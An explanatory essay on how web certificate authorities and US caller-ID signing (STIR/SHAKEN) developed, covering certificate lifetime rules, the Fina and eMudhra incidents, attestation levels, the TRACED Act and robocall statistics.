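Replacing a certificate used to mean paying a CA, proving control of the domain by hand and installing a file on the server. Many small sites never bothered, so their visitors had no protection at all. The free CA Let's Encrypt, which Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others announced in 2014 and opened to the public in December 2015, automated the work through a protocol called ACME. If the clinic uses it, this happens without any staff:

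- Software on the clinic's server creates a key pair and asks for a certificate for the clinic's domain.
- The CA replies with a random value.
- The software publishes the value, combined with a fingerprint of its account key, at a set address on the site or in the domain's directory records.
- The CA looks for it there, from several points on the internet so that an attacker who redirects traffic in one place cannot fool it.
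- The CA issues the certificate, and the software installs it and repeats the process before it expires.

Browser makers also discouraged websites from operating without certificates. In January 2017 Chrome began to mark unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

Firefox loaded roughly 30% of pages over HTTPS in 2014 and half by early 2017. In Chrome, according to Google, the share rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% around 2020, and had barely changed by October 2025. Free certificates and warnings arrived at about the same time, and large hosting companies turned on encryption for millions of customers in the same years, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. But the warnings would have been hard to justify if small sites had still had to pay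 for certificates to avoid them.

### From revocation to short lives

The industry was slow to accept Langley's 2011 proposal that certificates should last only a few days. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, at first allowed certificates to last five years, then 39 months. Its *Ballot 193* (2017) reduced the limit to 825 days. *Ballot SC22* (2019) proposed a further cut but failed because about two-thirds of the CAs voted against it. Apple then announced that from September 2020 its devices would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days, so CAs had to comply if they wanted their customers' sites to open on iPhones.

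When Apple proposed a limit of 47 days, no CA voted against it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour and five abstentions, with all four browser makers in favour. By then many CAs sold automated renewal, and they had probably also learned that Apple might act alone. The limit falls in steps, with dates that Hicks, in *47 day certificates*, sets out. The ballot also limits how long a CA may rely on an old check that the applicant controls the domain. Adding the two limits together gives the longest time that a certificate can remain valid after the last check:

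| Certificates issued | Longest life | Longest reuse of a domain check | Longest time since the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

This matters when a domain changes hands. If the clinic let its domain lapse and someone else bought it, the clinic could still hold a valid certificate for a site it no longer controlled. Under the old limits, that could have lasted more than two years after the last check.

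The ballot's main argument against relying on revocation is that it requires too many parties to act, whereas a browser can enforce an expiry date by itself. DigiCert now issues certificates valid for at most 199 days, one day under the limit, according to its *TLS SSL certificate validity*.

TWCA, a Taiwanese CA that abstained, thought the last step too drastic. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* quotes its statement that nobody could show users how much risk remained at 100 days, and that sites unable to automate might go back to unencrypted HTTP. The first objection seems fair, because the ballot gives reasons for shorter lifetimes but no estimate of the harm each step would prevent. The second depends partly on how browsers treat unencrypted sites. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI ditches TLS client authentication* reported Google's plan to make Chrome use HTTPS by default from October 2026,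 which would make going back less attractive.

Online revocation checks are disappearing. The Forum made them optional for CAs in 2023. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt shut down its server for these checks, which had been receiving about 340 billion a month at the start of the year. Chrome and Firefox instead download lists of revoked certificates in advance and check certificates against them on the user's device, so an attacker cannot defeat the check by blocking a single request. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days, close to what Langley had wanted.

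### Twelve false certificates that Cloudflare missed

Millions of devices look up websites through a public directory server that Cloudflare runs at the address 1.1.1.1. Anyone able to impersonate that server could send those devices to the wrong machines. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

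Fina revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes and several others within a few minutes, so someone there apparently noticed mistakes and then repeated them. Others remained valid for weeks or months. All twelve were visible in the public logs. On 1 September 2025 somebody pointed one out on the discussion site Hacker News. Two people then reported the problem through Cloudflare's channel for security reports, but staff misjudged both messages. Cloudflare began to respond only on 3 September, after a report reached a public mailing list. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, noted the same day that three of the certificates were still valid.

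Cloudflare, which operates certificate logs and sells a monitoring service, admitted that it had failed to monitor certificates issued for its own IP address. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that named IP addresses. Staff had also not switched it on for every domain, because it produced too many routine alerts to review by hand. A small clinic with one website would get far fewer alerts, but would probably have nobody assigned to read them.

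Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included it. Most software that looks up addresses does not require certificates to be logged, so it would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky for that reason.

### eMudhra, October 2026

In April 2025, the Indian CA eMudhra was creating keys for new intermediate certificates when a faulty script produced a second, much weaker set. The two sets had similar labels, and eMudhra published certificates for eight of the weak keys. The error went unnoticed for almost 18 months.

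These were elliptic-curve keys, a newer kind than RSA. The private key is a number d, and the public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve and the multiplication follows the curve's own arithmetic. d should have more than 100 digits, which makes it impractical to work back from d × G to d. In eMudhra's weak keys d was always below 256, and in one it was 4. An attacker only had to calculate 1 × G, 2 × G and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight keys on his laptop in under a second. The certificates passed every format check, so the only way to find the fault was to try to recover the private keys.

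On 17 October 2026, a researcher known as Wayne used each of eMudhra's exposed signing keys to sign the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" and sent the results to eMudhra and the browser makers. Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*, reports that Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight intermediate certificates the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. Anyone with a key could have forged a certificate for any website. But the certificate logs contained no website certificate issued from these intermediates, and *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) concludes that attackers could not have fooled browsers that require certificates to be logged.

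Mozilla and Google also removed the root above the weak keys. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing, and Mozilla's *eMudhra* incident file links to complaints that two Indian government sites no longer loaded. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced a more gradual cut-off for eMudhra's other root. Certificates logged by 16 November 2026 will work until they expire, which under the 200-day limit will be early June 2027 at the latest. Google said it was cutting off this root because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight keys.

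eMudhra announced on 22 October that it would leave the business. Its chairman blamed the cost of compliance and competition from free certificates, as well as attention on social media that he thought "out of proportion", according to Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*. By mid-November Microsoft had withdrawn its trust too, and iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported the revocation of eight more of its CAs.

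Removing eMudhra's own root still left a path of trust to the eight weak keys, because another CA, Sectigo, had also signed them all. Cross-signing lets software that trusts one CA accept another's certificates. According to an incident report published by Mozilla, Google told the Japanese CA SECOM in August 2026 that one of SECOM's cross-certificates had extended Chrome's trust to intermediates run by a third organisation, which Google had not approved in that role.

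### What made repair possible

Browser makers could enforce rules because they decide which certificates their software accepts, and a site loses business at once when its visitors see a warning. Only four browser makers voted on the 47-day limit, so they could coordinate easily, and Apple had already shown that one could enforce a rule alone. No company holds a comparable position in telephone networks, and enforcement there has been much weaker.

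This power has its own risks. Google makes the most widely used browser, runs logs and operates its own CA, and it also decides which rival CAs Chrome will trust. Its decisions can also set deadlines for people who have done nothing wrong. For example, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that from March 2027 Chrome will show warnings on sites that rely on certain CA keys of a type called P-256. The European Union's 2024 digital identity law limits this power somewhat by requiring browsers to recognise website certificates from CAs that member states have approved. Hundreds of researchers had objected that this would make it harder to expel a bad CA, and the final text leaves browser makers some room to act.

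Public evidence made the browsers' decisions easier to defend. In 2011 outsiders depended largely on what Comodo and DigiNotar chose to tell them, whereas in 2015 anyone could compare Symantec's account with the logs. Evidence alone would probably not have been enough to remove such a large CA, because its customers needed another CA to switch to. Automation has since made switching easier, and shorter certificate lifetimes limit how long browsers must keep accepting an expelled CA's old certificates.

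Software outside the browser has gained much less from these changes. Helme points out that most programs written in languages such as Python, Go and Java check neither logs nor revocation by default. They trust the list of CAs stored on the machine until somebody updates it. If Ana's assistant had contacted the clinic's server through such a program before October 2026, it could have accepted a forged certificate that her browser would have refused.

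## Caller ID without proof and the design of signed calls, up to 2019

Browsers could refuse a site whose certificate failed, but telephone companies long had nothing comparable to check. When someone places a call, the caller's carrier sends a set-up message, which each carrier along the route passes to the next. The message contains the caller's number and the number being called. Carriers need only the number being called to connect the call, so it goes through even if the caller's number is false.

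*Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) explains why carriers could tolerate unverified caller ID for decades. The carriers were few, they knew and trusted one another, and regulators could punish any that passed on false numbers. Internet telephony removed those conditions. A voice provider could now operate from outside the country whose numbers it used, and the same company could be one carrier's customer and another's supplier.

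Most internet telephone services set up calls with the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). The caller's device fills in the "From" field of a SIP message, much as an email program does, and can put any number there. Providers therefore added a second field, P-Asserted-Identity, which only members of a trusted group may fill in. This field is unsigned, and the receiving provider cannot tell which member wrote the number. Peterson and colleagues judged the field "only as good as the least trustworthy member" of the group. Browsers' lists of CAs had the same problem in 2011.

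### Why people falsified numbers

Some callers wanted to pose as a particular person. Some voicemail systems played messages without a password to anyone who appeared to be calling from the owner's number. Criminals also called bank customers while posing as the bank, or called banks while posing as customers.

Other callers only wanted to hide and didn't care whose number they showed. A telemarketer who changed numbers every few calls was hard to block and slow to trace, because each carrier on the route had to search its records by the number called and the time of the call. Peterson and colleagues describe an extortion scheme in which a caller posing as a debt collector demanded money from an organisation. If it didn't pay, the criminals flooded its lines with calls from false numbers until genuine callers could not get through.

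A legal ban would not have deterred people who were already committing fraud or extortion. It would also have restricted honest callers, who sometimes have good reason to show a number other than their own.

### Showing another party's number lawfully

A doctor who phones a patient from her own mobile may want the patient's screen to show the clinic's number, so that the patient doesn't ring her mobile at the weekend. A call centre working for a bank shows the bank's number because the bank's customers expect to see it. Peterson and colleagues counted both as legitimate uses and required any new system to support them, so it could not simply reject every call that showed a number other than the caller's own.

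This is a case of one party acting for another on the telephone network, but it looks more like impersonation than delegation. The customer's screen shows only the bank, with no room for "this call centre, for the bank". The bank didn't have to give the call centre any credential comparable to the password Ana might give her assistant, so it had nothing to revoke. It could end the contract, but it had no technical means of stopping the call centre from showing the bank's number afterwards.

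### The signing standard that hardly anyone used

In August 2006, the IETF published RFC 4474, a standard for signing SIP calls. A server for the caller's domain signed several fields of the set-up message, including "From", and its entire body. The receiving side checked the signature with the domain's certificate. Jon Peterson co-wrote the standard, and eight years later he and his colleagues gave two main reasons for its failure.

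One problem was that companies between the caller and the recipient routinely altered what the server had signed. The body of a SIP call request contains the network address where the other side should send its audio. The RFC 4474 signature covered this address so that an attacker could not divert the conversation. But many providers had equipment at the edge of their networks that replaced such addresses, either to hide the internal layout or because the original address worked only inside one building. Suppose the clinic's telephone asked for audio at 10.0.0.12, a private address, and its provider changed this to a public one. The digest would no longer match, so a legitimate call would fail the check.

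The other reason was that nobody could prove a right to a number. The certificates covered domain names, but most callers used telephone numbers, so a signature from a carrier's domain did not show that the carrier had been assigned the number in the call. A dishonest company on the route could remove the signature, change the number and sign the message again under its own domain, and the recipient would not know that a different domain should have signed. A browser can compare a certificate with the name the user asked for, but someone answering a call has no expected name to check against.

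Calls from the older network made both problems worse. A gateway that moves a call onto the internet has to write a new SIP message, using whatever calling number it received. It cannot check whether that number is genuine, so it is unclear how far anyone could rely on its signature.

Another proposal, VIPR, avoided certificates for phone numbers by using the telephone network as a test. After an ordinary call, the two office telephone systems would contact each other over the internet and compare details such as the call's start and end times. If the details matched, the system that had received the call would issue a token for later calls. This could work between firms that called each other regularly, but a robocall usually comes from a number that has never called before.

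### From STIR to SHAKEN

The IETF tried again with a working group called Secure Telephone Identity Revisited, or STIR. Its token standard, *PASSporT* (Wendt and Peterson, 2018), requires signing far less of the call than RFC 4474 did. The basic token covers the calling number, the number called and the time. Equipment along the route can therefore change the address the audio is sent to without breaking the signature, but the basic token no longer prevents someone on the route from diverting the audio. An optional field can protect the keys that encrypt the audio.

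STIR did not specify how a national telephone industry should use the token. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a North American standards body, and the SIP Forum, a trade association, defined this in a companion standard called SHAKEN ("Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs").

Because SHAKEN was written with North American networks in mind, put Ana's clinic in Philadelphia for a moment. The receptionist rings Ana to say that her doctor is ill. The call then goes through these steps, assuming that every network on the route uses SIP:

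1. The clinic's provider, called the originating provider, recognises its customer and decides how strongly it can vouch for the number.
2. It writes the details into a PASSporT (short for "Personal Assertion Token") and signs it with its private key.
3. It places the PASSporT in the "Identity" header of the SIP message and sends the message on.
4. Ana's provider, called the terminating provider, fetches the signer's certificate from the web address in the token.
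5. It checks that an approved CA issued the certificate, and uses the public key in it to verify the signature.
6. It compares the numbers and the time in the token with those of the call, and decides whether to connect, label or block it.

Decoded, the PASSporT for this call has a header and a payload:

```
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "ppt": "shaken",
  "typ": "passport",
  "x5u": "https://certs.provider.example/shaken.cer"
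}
{
  "attest": "A",
  "dest": {"tn": ["12155550187"]},
  "iat": 1570543200,
  "orig": {"tn": "12155550142"},
  "origid": "7d5f3c1e-2b64-4a0f-9c38-51e0a6d2b9f4"
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this call |
|---|---|
| alg | The signature method, which uses elliptic-curve keys |
| ppt | The type of PASSporT, which tells the recipient to expect the two fields that SHAKEN adds |
| typ | Identifies the token as a PASSporT |
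| x5u | Where to find the originating provider's certificate |
| attest | The attestation level: how well the provider knows the caller and the caller's right to the number |
| dest | The number called, which is Ana's |
| iat | When the call began, in seconds since the start of 1970: 10 a.m. in Philadelphia on 8 October 2019 |
| orig | The calling number, which is the clinic's |
| origid | A code that helps the originating provider find where the call entered its network |

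The real token has no spaces or line breaks, because one extra character would change the digest. The provider encodes it as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols but does not encrypt it, so any company that handles the call can read it.

A thief who copied the token could not use it for long. If he attached it to a call to somebody else, "dest" would not match the number called, and if he used it to call Ana the next day, the token's timestamp would be too old.

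Ana's provider can't check the two fields that SHAKEN adds, "attest" and "origid", against the call message, because nothing in the message corresponds to them (Wendt and Barnes, 2019, *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension*). The signature shows that nobody changed the fields on the way, but Ana's provider has to trust that the clinic's provider set them correctly.

Assigning "origid" codes also involves a choice between privacy and usefulness. Wendt and Barnes recommend a new code for every call, so that outsiders cannot tell which callers share a service. ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* suggests that a provider might use one code for a customer or group of customers, which could help establish a source's reputation. A stable code could make it easier for a receiving provider to recognise a persistent nuisance caller, but also to track an innocent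 one.

Ana sees none of this. Wendt and Barnes expect providers to remove the token before a call leaves their trusted group of networks, and most customers' telephones are outside it. Her telephone company checks the call for her and decides what, if anything, to show, whereas her browser checks a website's certificate on her own device.

### Attestation levels A, B and C

SHAKEN has three attestation levels. ATIS reproduces the conditions from the 2019 standard, and apart from small differences in wording they are still in force:

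| Level | What must be true of the provider that signs |
|---|---|
| A, full attestation | It is responsible for originating the call onto the internet-based telephone network. It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify that customer. It has also established a verified association between the customer and the calling number. |
| B, partial attestation | It is responsible for originating the call and can identify its customer, with whom it has a direct, authenticated relationship, but it has not established a verified association with the calling number. |
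| C, gateway attestation | It has no relationship with whoever initiated the call, as when a call arrives through an international gateway. |

*PASSporT SHAKEN Extension (SHAKEN)*, a draft by Wendt and Barnes (2018), included a further condition for C, that the provider is where the call enters its internet telephone network. The US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, says in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) that the current standard also permits C whenever a provider cannot meet the conditions for A or B.

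A call can receive a low level even when the number shown is genuine. If the doctor calls from her mobile and shows the clinic's number, her mobile company knows who she is, but it should sign at B unless it has evidence that she may use that number. A genuine call from a relative abroad may arrive with a C.

Level A depends largely on a "verified association", which the standards define rather loosely. Wendt and Barnes (2019) say that it typically links a customer with the device that placed the call, such as a subscriber's account with a particular SIM card. ATIS's framework instead links the customer with the number, which the provider might have assigned to the customer or the customer might have shown evidence of a right to use. Both tests give the same answer for an ordinary mobile subscriber, but they may differ for a call centre using a bank's number, because a provider can recognise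 the call centre's equipment without knowing whether the bank agreed to lend the number.

The "customer" may also be a reseller, which sells the service on to callers the provider has never dealt with. ATIS allows the provider to sign these calls at A. If the right to the number belongs to the reseller's client, ATIS says the reseller should give assurances that it can trace the client and the client's authorization. The receiving provider then relies on the originating provider, which relies on the reseller. The system cannot detect when a provider marks calls A without justification, as some later did.

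### Who may sign calls

The 2011 break-ins at certificate authorities led Peterson and colleagues to warn against "excessive pluralism" in choosing authorities for telephone numbers. They saw no need for several organisations with competing claims to certify the same number. ATIS's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2026) sets out SHAKEN's structure, which is accordingly more centralised than the web's.

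Each country or region has one Governance Authority, which decides who may obtain certificates and who may issue them. A Policy Administrator applies those rules and maintains a list of approved CAs, which it supplies to providers so they don't each have to choose whom to trust. In the United States, the Policy Administrator is the company iconectiv, which had approved 11 CAs by April 2026, according to the FCC.

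To get a certificate, the clinic's provider registers with the Policy Administrator. If the provider qualifies, the Policy Administrator gives it a signed Service Provider Code token, which identifies it by a code that a regulator or numbering administrator has assigned. The provider then creates a key pair and applies to any approved CA, usually through ACME, the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses. The CA checks the token instead of control of a domain. The provider puts the certificate on a web server, where other providers can fetch it. Certificates expire, so the provider has to present a token again for each new one.

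Under US rules, as the FCC describes them, an applicant for a token must have a current registration form on file, hold an Operating Company Number, and have certified how it deals with robocalls. The FCC says these conditions include no assessment of whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

The token makes it harder for a careless CA to certify a stranger, but it might not help if someone broke into a CA. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar could skip the token check, and providers would still accept the certificate. ATIS also allows a provider to run its own CA if the Policy Administrator approves. The provider then issues its own certificates, although it still needs a token.

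A more basic weakness is that a SHAKEN certificate identifies a provider but doesn't list the numbers it may sign for. Any provider with a certificate can therefore vouch for any number, much as a web CA in 2011 could vouch for any site. The only indication that the provider checked the caller's right to use the number is its own "A" attestation. Peterson and colleagues had described a chain in which authority would narrow at each step from regulator to carrier, reseller and user. SHAKEN's designers stopped at the carrier, probably because people keep their numbers when they change companies and businesses place calls through several providers at once. Delegate certificates, added later, can extend the chain beyond the carrier.

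### A number and a provider's word

Even when every provider is honest, the signature covers only a number and what the provider says about it. ATIS states that the Identity header conveys no customer identity beyond the calling number, which may not identify one person. The signature also doesn't cover the name on Ana's screen, which her own provider may look up in a separate database. Peterson and colleagues deliberately left checking names out of their project, along with the reverse problem of proving to the caller who has answered.

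A call from the clinic's telephone would produce the same token whether the speaker was the doctor, a receptionist, a burglar, a recording or an AI agent. The token also doesn't show whether the clinic asked the speaker to call, or why they are calling, so a caller with an A attestation could be confirming an appointment or asking for Ana's bank details. The IETF's *VESPER Use Cases* (2025) noted that it was still uncertain who was responsible for a call and whether that party had authorized it.

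### The TRACED Act

Under voluntary signing, a provider that signed its calls paid for the equipment, but much of the benefit went to other providers' customers. Receiving providers also could not treat an unsigned call as suspicious as long as most honest calls were unsigned.

The U.S. Congress dealt with this through the *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (2019), usually called the TRACED Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 417 votes to 3 and the Senate by a voice vote, according to the Social Security Administration's *President Signs S. 151*. The president signed it on 30 December 2019.

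The Act required the FCC to make voice providers use STIR/SHAKEN in the parts of their networks that run on internet protocols. According to TransNexus' *Get ready for the STIR/SHAKEN call authentication mandate*, providers had 12 months to comply voluntarily, and a mandate would follow within 18 months of enactment, or by the end of June 2021. The FCC could give a provider more time for undue hardship if the provider took other steps against robocalls in the meantime.

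For older networks, the Act required only "reasonable measures" towards an effective call authentication system, without naming one. Messages on those networks have no place for the Identity header, so if the clinic's call crossed such a network on its way to Ana, it would lose its original signature. The next internet-based provider could sign the call again, but it would not know the clinic, so a call that began with an A would reach Ana's provider with a C at best.

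## What happened when signed calls became law, 2020–2026

Most American voice providers had to start signing calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave small providers (those with up to 100,000 lines) two more years. It later cut the extension to one year for small providers whose service ran entirely over other companies' connections, because it considered them likely sources of illegal robocalls. (A robocall is dialed by a machine or plays a recording, and some are legal, such as a clinic's appointment reminders.) Orders in 2022 and 2023 extended the requirement to carriers that bring in calls from abroad and to the first carrier that receives an unsigned call from the originating provider.

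Several exemptions remained in May 2026, when the FCC published a notice that reviewed the system and proposed changes. The TRACED Act still exempted older networks. Small satellite providers were also exempt, though only nine had claimed this. Another 338 providers said they could not obtain the token they needed for a certificate. FCC staff found that 272 of them had instead described a lack of network equipment on which to install signing software. Apart from nine relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities, which the FCC considered separately, none of the 338 had given a good reason.

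A separate exemption for providers that lack the necessary equipment matters more because it covers resellers. A reseller may be the only company that knows the caller, but the provider whose equipment places the call has to sign it. The FCC calls this a "knowledge gap".

### Signatures lost on the way

The FCC counts older networks among the biggest obstacles to call signing because they strip signatures from the calls that cross them. Carriers often hand a call to whichever carrier charges least, and that route may include an older network.

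Nobody publishes a nationwide count of calls that arrive signed. The best regular figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and measures the calls its customers receive from other providers. According to figures it gave the FCC, 49% of those calls arrived with a signature in October 2024 but only 38% in September 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8%, the highest the company has recorded. Some of the recent rise may come from a change in whose calls it measures, since the company described its sample as "well over a hundred" providers in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and as "hundreds" by the following August.

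The largest carriers do much better. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells robocall detection to carriers, reported that 84% of calls between seven top providers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, carried a verified signature in the first half of 2025. The figure for smaller carriers was only 21% (TNS, 2025). For the previous year, TNS had reported 86% between the top carriers, while the share of signed calls between the others fell by nearly 25%. TNS blamed the smaller carriers' older circuits.

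Some companies may choose those circuits on purpose. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some signers were sending calls over older segments "to launder their identity". ACA International, which represents debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers routed calls this way so that carriers would be less likely to block them. Neither gave figures for how often this happens. The FCC evidently doesn't know either, since it asks the industry in its notice what share of calls take these routes simply because they are cheap.

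### Evading the system without forging a signature

Illegal callers can use real numbers. Providers rent out numbers in bulk, and a fraudster who rents some has a right to use them, so an A attestation on his calls can be correct. Phishing sites with valid certificates exploit the same limit. Regulators have responded by looking harder at who gets numbers. In December 2025 the FCC changed what internet telephone companies must certify to obtain numbers directly, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Imposes New Requirements on VoIP Service Providers with Direct Access* (2025). In March 2026 it proposed new rules on how providers use, report and resell numbers, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Revising Numbering Policies to Combat Robocalls* (2026).

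Other callers use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and disguise internet calls as calls from ordinary mobile phones. The mobile company recognises its own SIM card and number, so it may sign the call at A without knowing who is speaking. TNS (2026) lists SIM boxes among the reasons an A now gives less assurance than it should.

The carrier that brings a foreign call into the United States should sign it at C, which ought to make these calls easier to spot. But a foreign operation can avoid this by setting up an American company. A consultant to the American Bankers Association found that most illegal calls originate inside the United States for this reason, and the person who speaks joins from overseas once somebody answers. A bank customer's provider would then see a domestic call, possibly signed at A.

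All of this is easier with a carrier that asks its customers few questions, and such carriers seem to be few. ZipDX, a conferencing company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 for 90%. Cutting off such a carrier may not stop the business behind it. The Industry Traceback Group, the consortium that traces suspicious calls, has identified groups of providers that appear to be the same business under different names.

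### False attestations

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received robocalls that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice and displayed a false number. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had signed 3,978 of these calls at A. Lingo had relied on its customer's certification that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. The company later agreed to pay $1 million.

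Lingo's practice was careless, but the standard did not rule it out. ATIS lets each provider decide what gives a customer the right to use a number, and its examples of acceptable evidence include a business agreement. The FCC now says a general promise by the customer is not enough.

The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. A B on such a call isn't necessarily false, because it doesn't claim that the phone company verified the caller's right to the number. The combined figure therefore doesn't show how many phone companies falsely made that claim.

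TNS has a cleaner test because it looked at calls from invalid numbers. No customer can have a right to use these numbers, so an A on such a call is always wrong. In the first half of 2025, smaller carriers put an A on 57% of their calls from invalid numbers. Certain top carriers did so on about 8%, so even large companies with reputations to lose made some mistakes.

The FCC's notice explains improper attestations in two ways that don't fit together well. One paragraph gives the "primary cause" as vagueness about what the criteria require, and the next gives the "main driver" as the presence of bad providers. TNS's figures suggest that both matter. Clearer definitions should help with the top carriers' 8%, but would do little about a provider that knows its customer is a fraud.

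### What an A tells the person who answers

TransNexus's figures for August 2026 allow a rough estimate of how well a call's attestation level predicts whether it is a robocall. The company reports that 33.8% of the calls its customers received had an A attestation, 5.7% a B and 8.0% a C. Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, and the robocall figures for A, B and C were 1.6%, 3.8% and 7.8%. These three figures must be rates within each level, because as shares of all calls they would add up to 13.2%, about four times the reported total.

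Multiplying each level's share of calls by its robocall rate gives the number of robocalls at that level per 100 calls received. For A, this is 33.8 × 0.016 = 0.54.

| Attestation | Calls per 100 | Robocall rate | Robocalls per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 1.6% | 0.54 |
| B | 5.7 | 3.8% | 0.22 |
| C | 8.0 | 7.8% | 0.62 |
| No level reported | 52.5 | 3.5% | 1.82 |
| All calls | 100 | 3.2% | 3.20 |

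TransNexus doesn't publish the fourth row, which is the total minus the first three rows and is less certain than they are. The three levels add up to 47.5% of calls, but 54.8% arrived signed. Of every 100 calls, the fourth row therefore includes 45.2 unsigned calls and 7.3 signed calls with no reported level. TransNexus doesn't explain the 7.3, which may include calls whose signatures failed verification. The September 2025 figures had a smaller gap of the same kind. The fourth row is also correct only if "all calls" includes unsigned ones. TransNexus may have meant all signed calls, since it gives the figure under a heading about signed robocalls. In that case, the rows for A, B and C would still hold, but the fourth would not.

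On these figures, Ana could expect about three robocalls in 100 calls without knowing their attestations, and between one and two if all of them had an A. An A therefore halves a risk that was already small. A C more than doubles that risk, but a provider that blocked every C call would also block about twelve other calls for each robocall. TransNexus counts robocalls and does not measure fraud directly, so its figures may miss scammers who dial by hand. The rates also vary from month to month. The B rate fell by 14.4% in December 2025, after rising sharply in the previous two months.

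The signer's identity can be a much better indicator of robocalls than the attestation level. TransNexus looked separately at the ten providers with the highest proportion of robocalls among the calls they signed. These providers gave an A to 71% of their calls, and 69% of the calls they signed at C were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C calls overall.

Numeracle, which sells identity checks for business callers, told the FCC in October 2025 that "48 percent of illegal calls are A-attested". That is a share of illegal calls, whereas TransNexus's 1.6% is the share of A-attested calls that were robocalls. To compare the two, we can calculate the share of robocalls in the table that had an A, which is 0.54 out of 3.2, or 17%. Leaving out calls without a reported level raises it to 0.54 out of 1.38, or 39%. The remaining difference could easily come from the choice of calls, since Numeracle's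 figure is from an earlier period and illegal calls are not the same as robocalls.

Numeracle also reported that the providers that signed the most robocalls gave 93.4% of them an A. That figure covers only those providers, so it does not show what an A means on an ordinary call.

### How signatures help with tracing and filtering

To trace a suspicious call without a signature, an investigator has to question each carrier in turn, working back along the route. Each has 24 hours to reply, so tracing a call through five carriers could take five days even if all of them obey the rule. If a signature is still attached when the call arrives, it identifies the signer immediately. ZipDX told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks.

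Tracing works even when the attestation is false, because a provider that signs a call cannot plausibly deny vouching for it. Lingo's A attestations misled anyone who relied on them but also left a record of what Lingo had done.

Signatures also help with filtering, because the software providers use to decide which calls to block or label as likely spam takes attestations as one of its inputs. SHAKEN's designers expected each signer to acquire a reputation, which receiving providers could use to decide how to treat its calls. The contrast between the ten worst signers and everyone else suggests this is a sound idea, at least for calls that still have a signature when they arrive.

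The evidence that signing has reduced robocalls is much weaker. TNS (2024) reported that unwanted robocalls from the top seven carriers' numbers fell by 2% in 2023, and its communications president called STIR/SHAKEN "a rising tide lifting all boats". A 2% fall in one year could have many causes, and TNS acknowledged that smaller carriers were benefiting more slowly.

Filtering by attestation can also hurt legitimate callers. Convo, whose relay service lets deaf people make calls through a sign-language interpreter, told the FCC that its voice provider planned to sign its users' calls at C. Convo said it had no commercially feasible way to prevent this, and feared that other providers would block the calls or mark them as spam.

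### Paid by volume

Numeracle told the FCC that nobody should rely on originating carriers to investigate their own customers, because the carriers' pay depends on "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle sells such investigations, so it has an interest in saying this. But the FCC also concluded that the wish for revenue deters some carriers from even basic checks on one another.

The National Consumer Law Center gave the example of a provider called SK Teleco. Other companies kept accepting its calls after learning from repeated tracebacks that it was a source of scams. A company that refused the calls would have lost the revenue, probably to a competitor willing to carry them.

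The FCC is also worried that providers might sell better attestations, for example by telling a customer to buy an extra product if it wants an A-level attestation. It asked for evidence of this but cited none. ZipDX described another abuse, in which providers deliberately sign calls at too low a level because they think those calls will attract less scrutiny.

### A lenient Governance Authority

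As of May 2026, the Governance Authority had permanently revoked providers' signing tokens on its own initiative only when they failed to pay their fees or to supply the revenue figures used to calculate them. It had revoked some other tokens after the FCC took action against the providers. It had also approached some providers about improper attestations, but they either corrected the problem in time or got their tokens back.

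The FCC knew of no case in which the Governance Authority had suspended or removed a CA, whereas browser makers had expelled Symantec when it was one of the web's largest CAs. FCC staff had heard that certain CAs issued a disproportionate number of the certificates used for improper attestations, though the agency called this evidence anecdotal. The Governance Authority had no published policy for choosing CAs, and no conflict-of-interest rule for CAs that are also telephone providers or share an owner with one.

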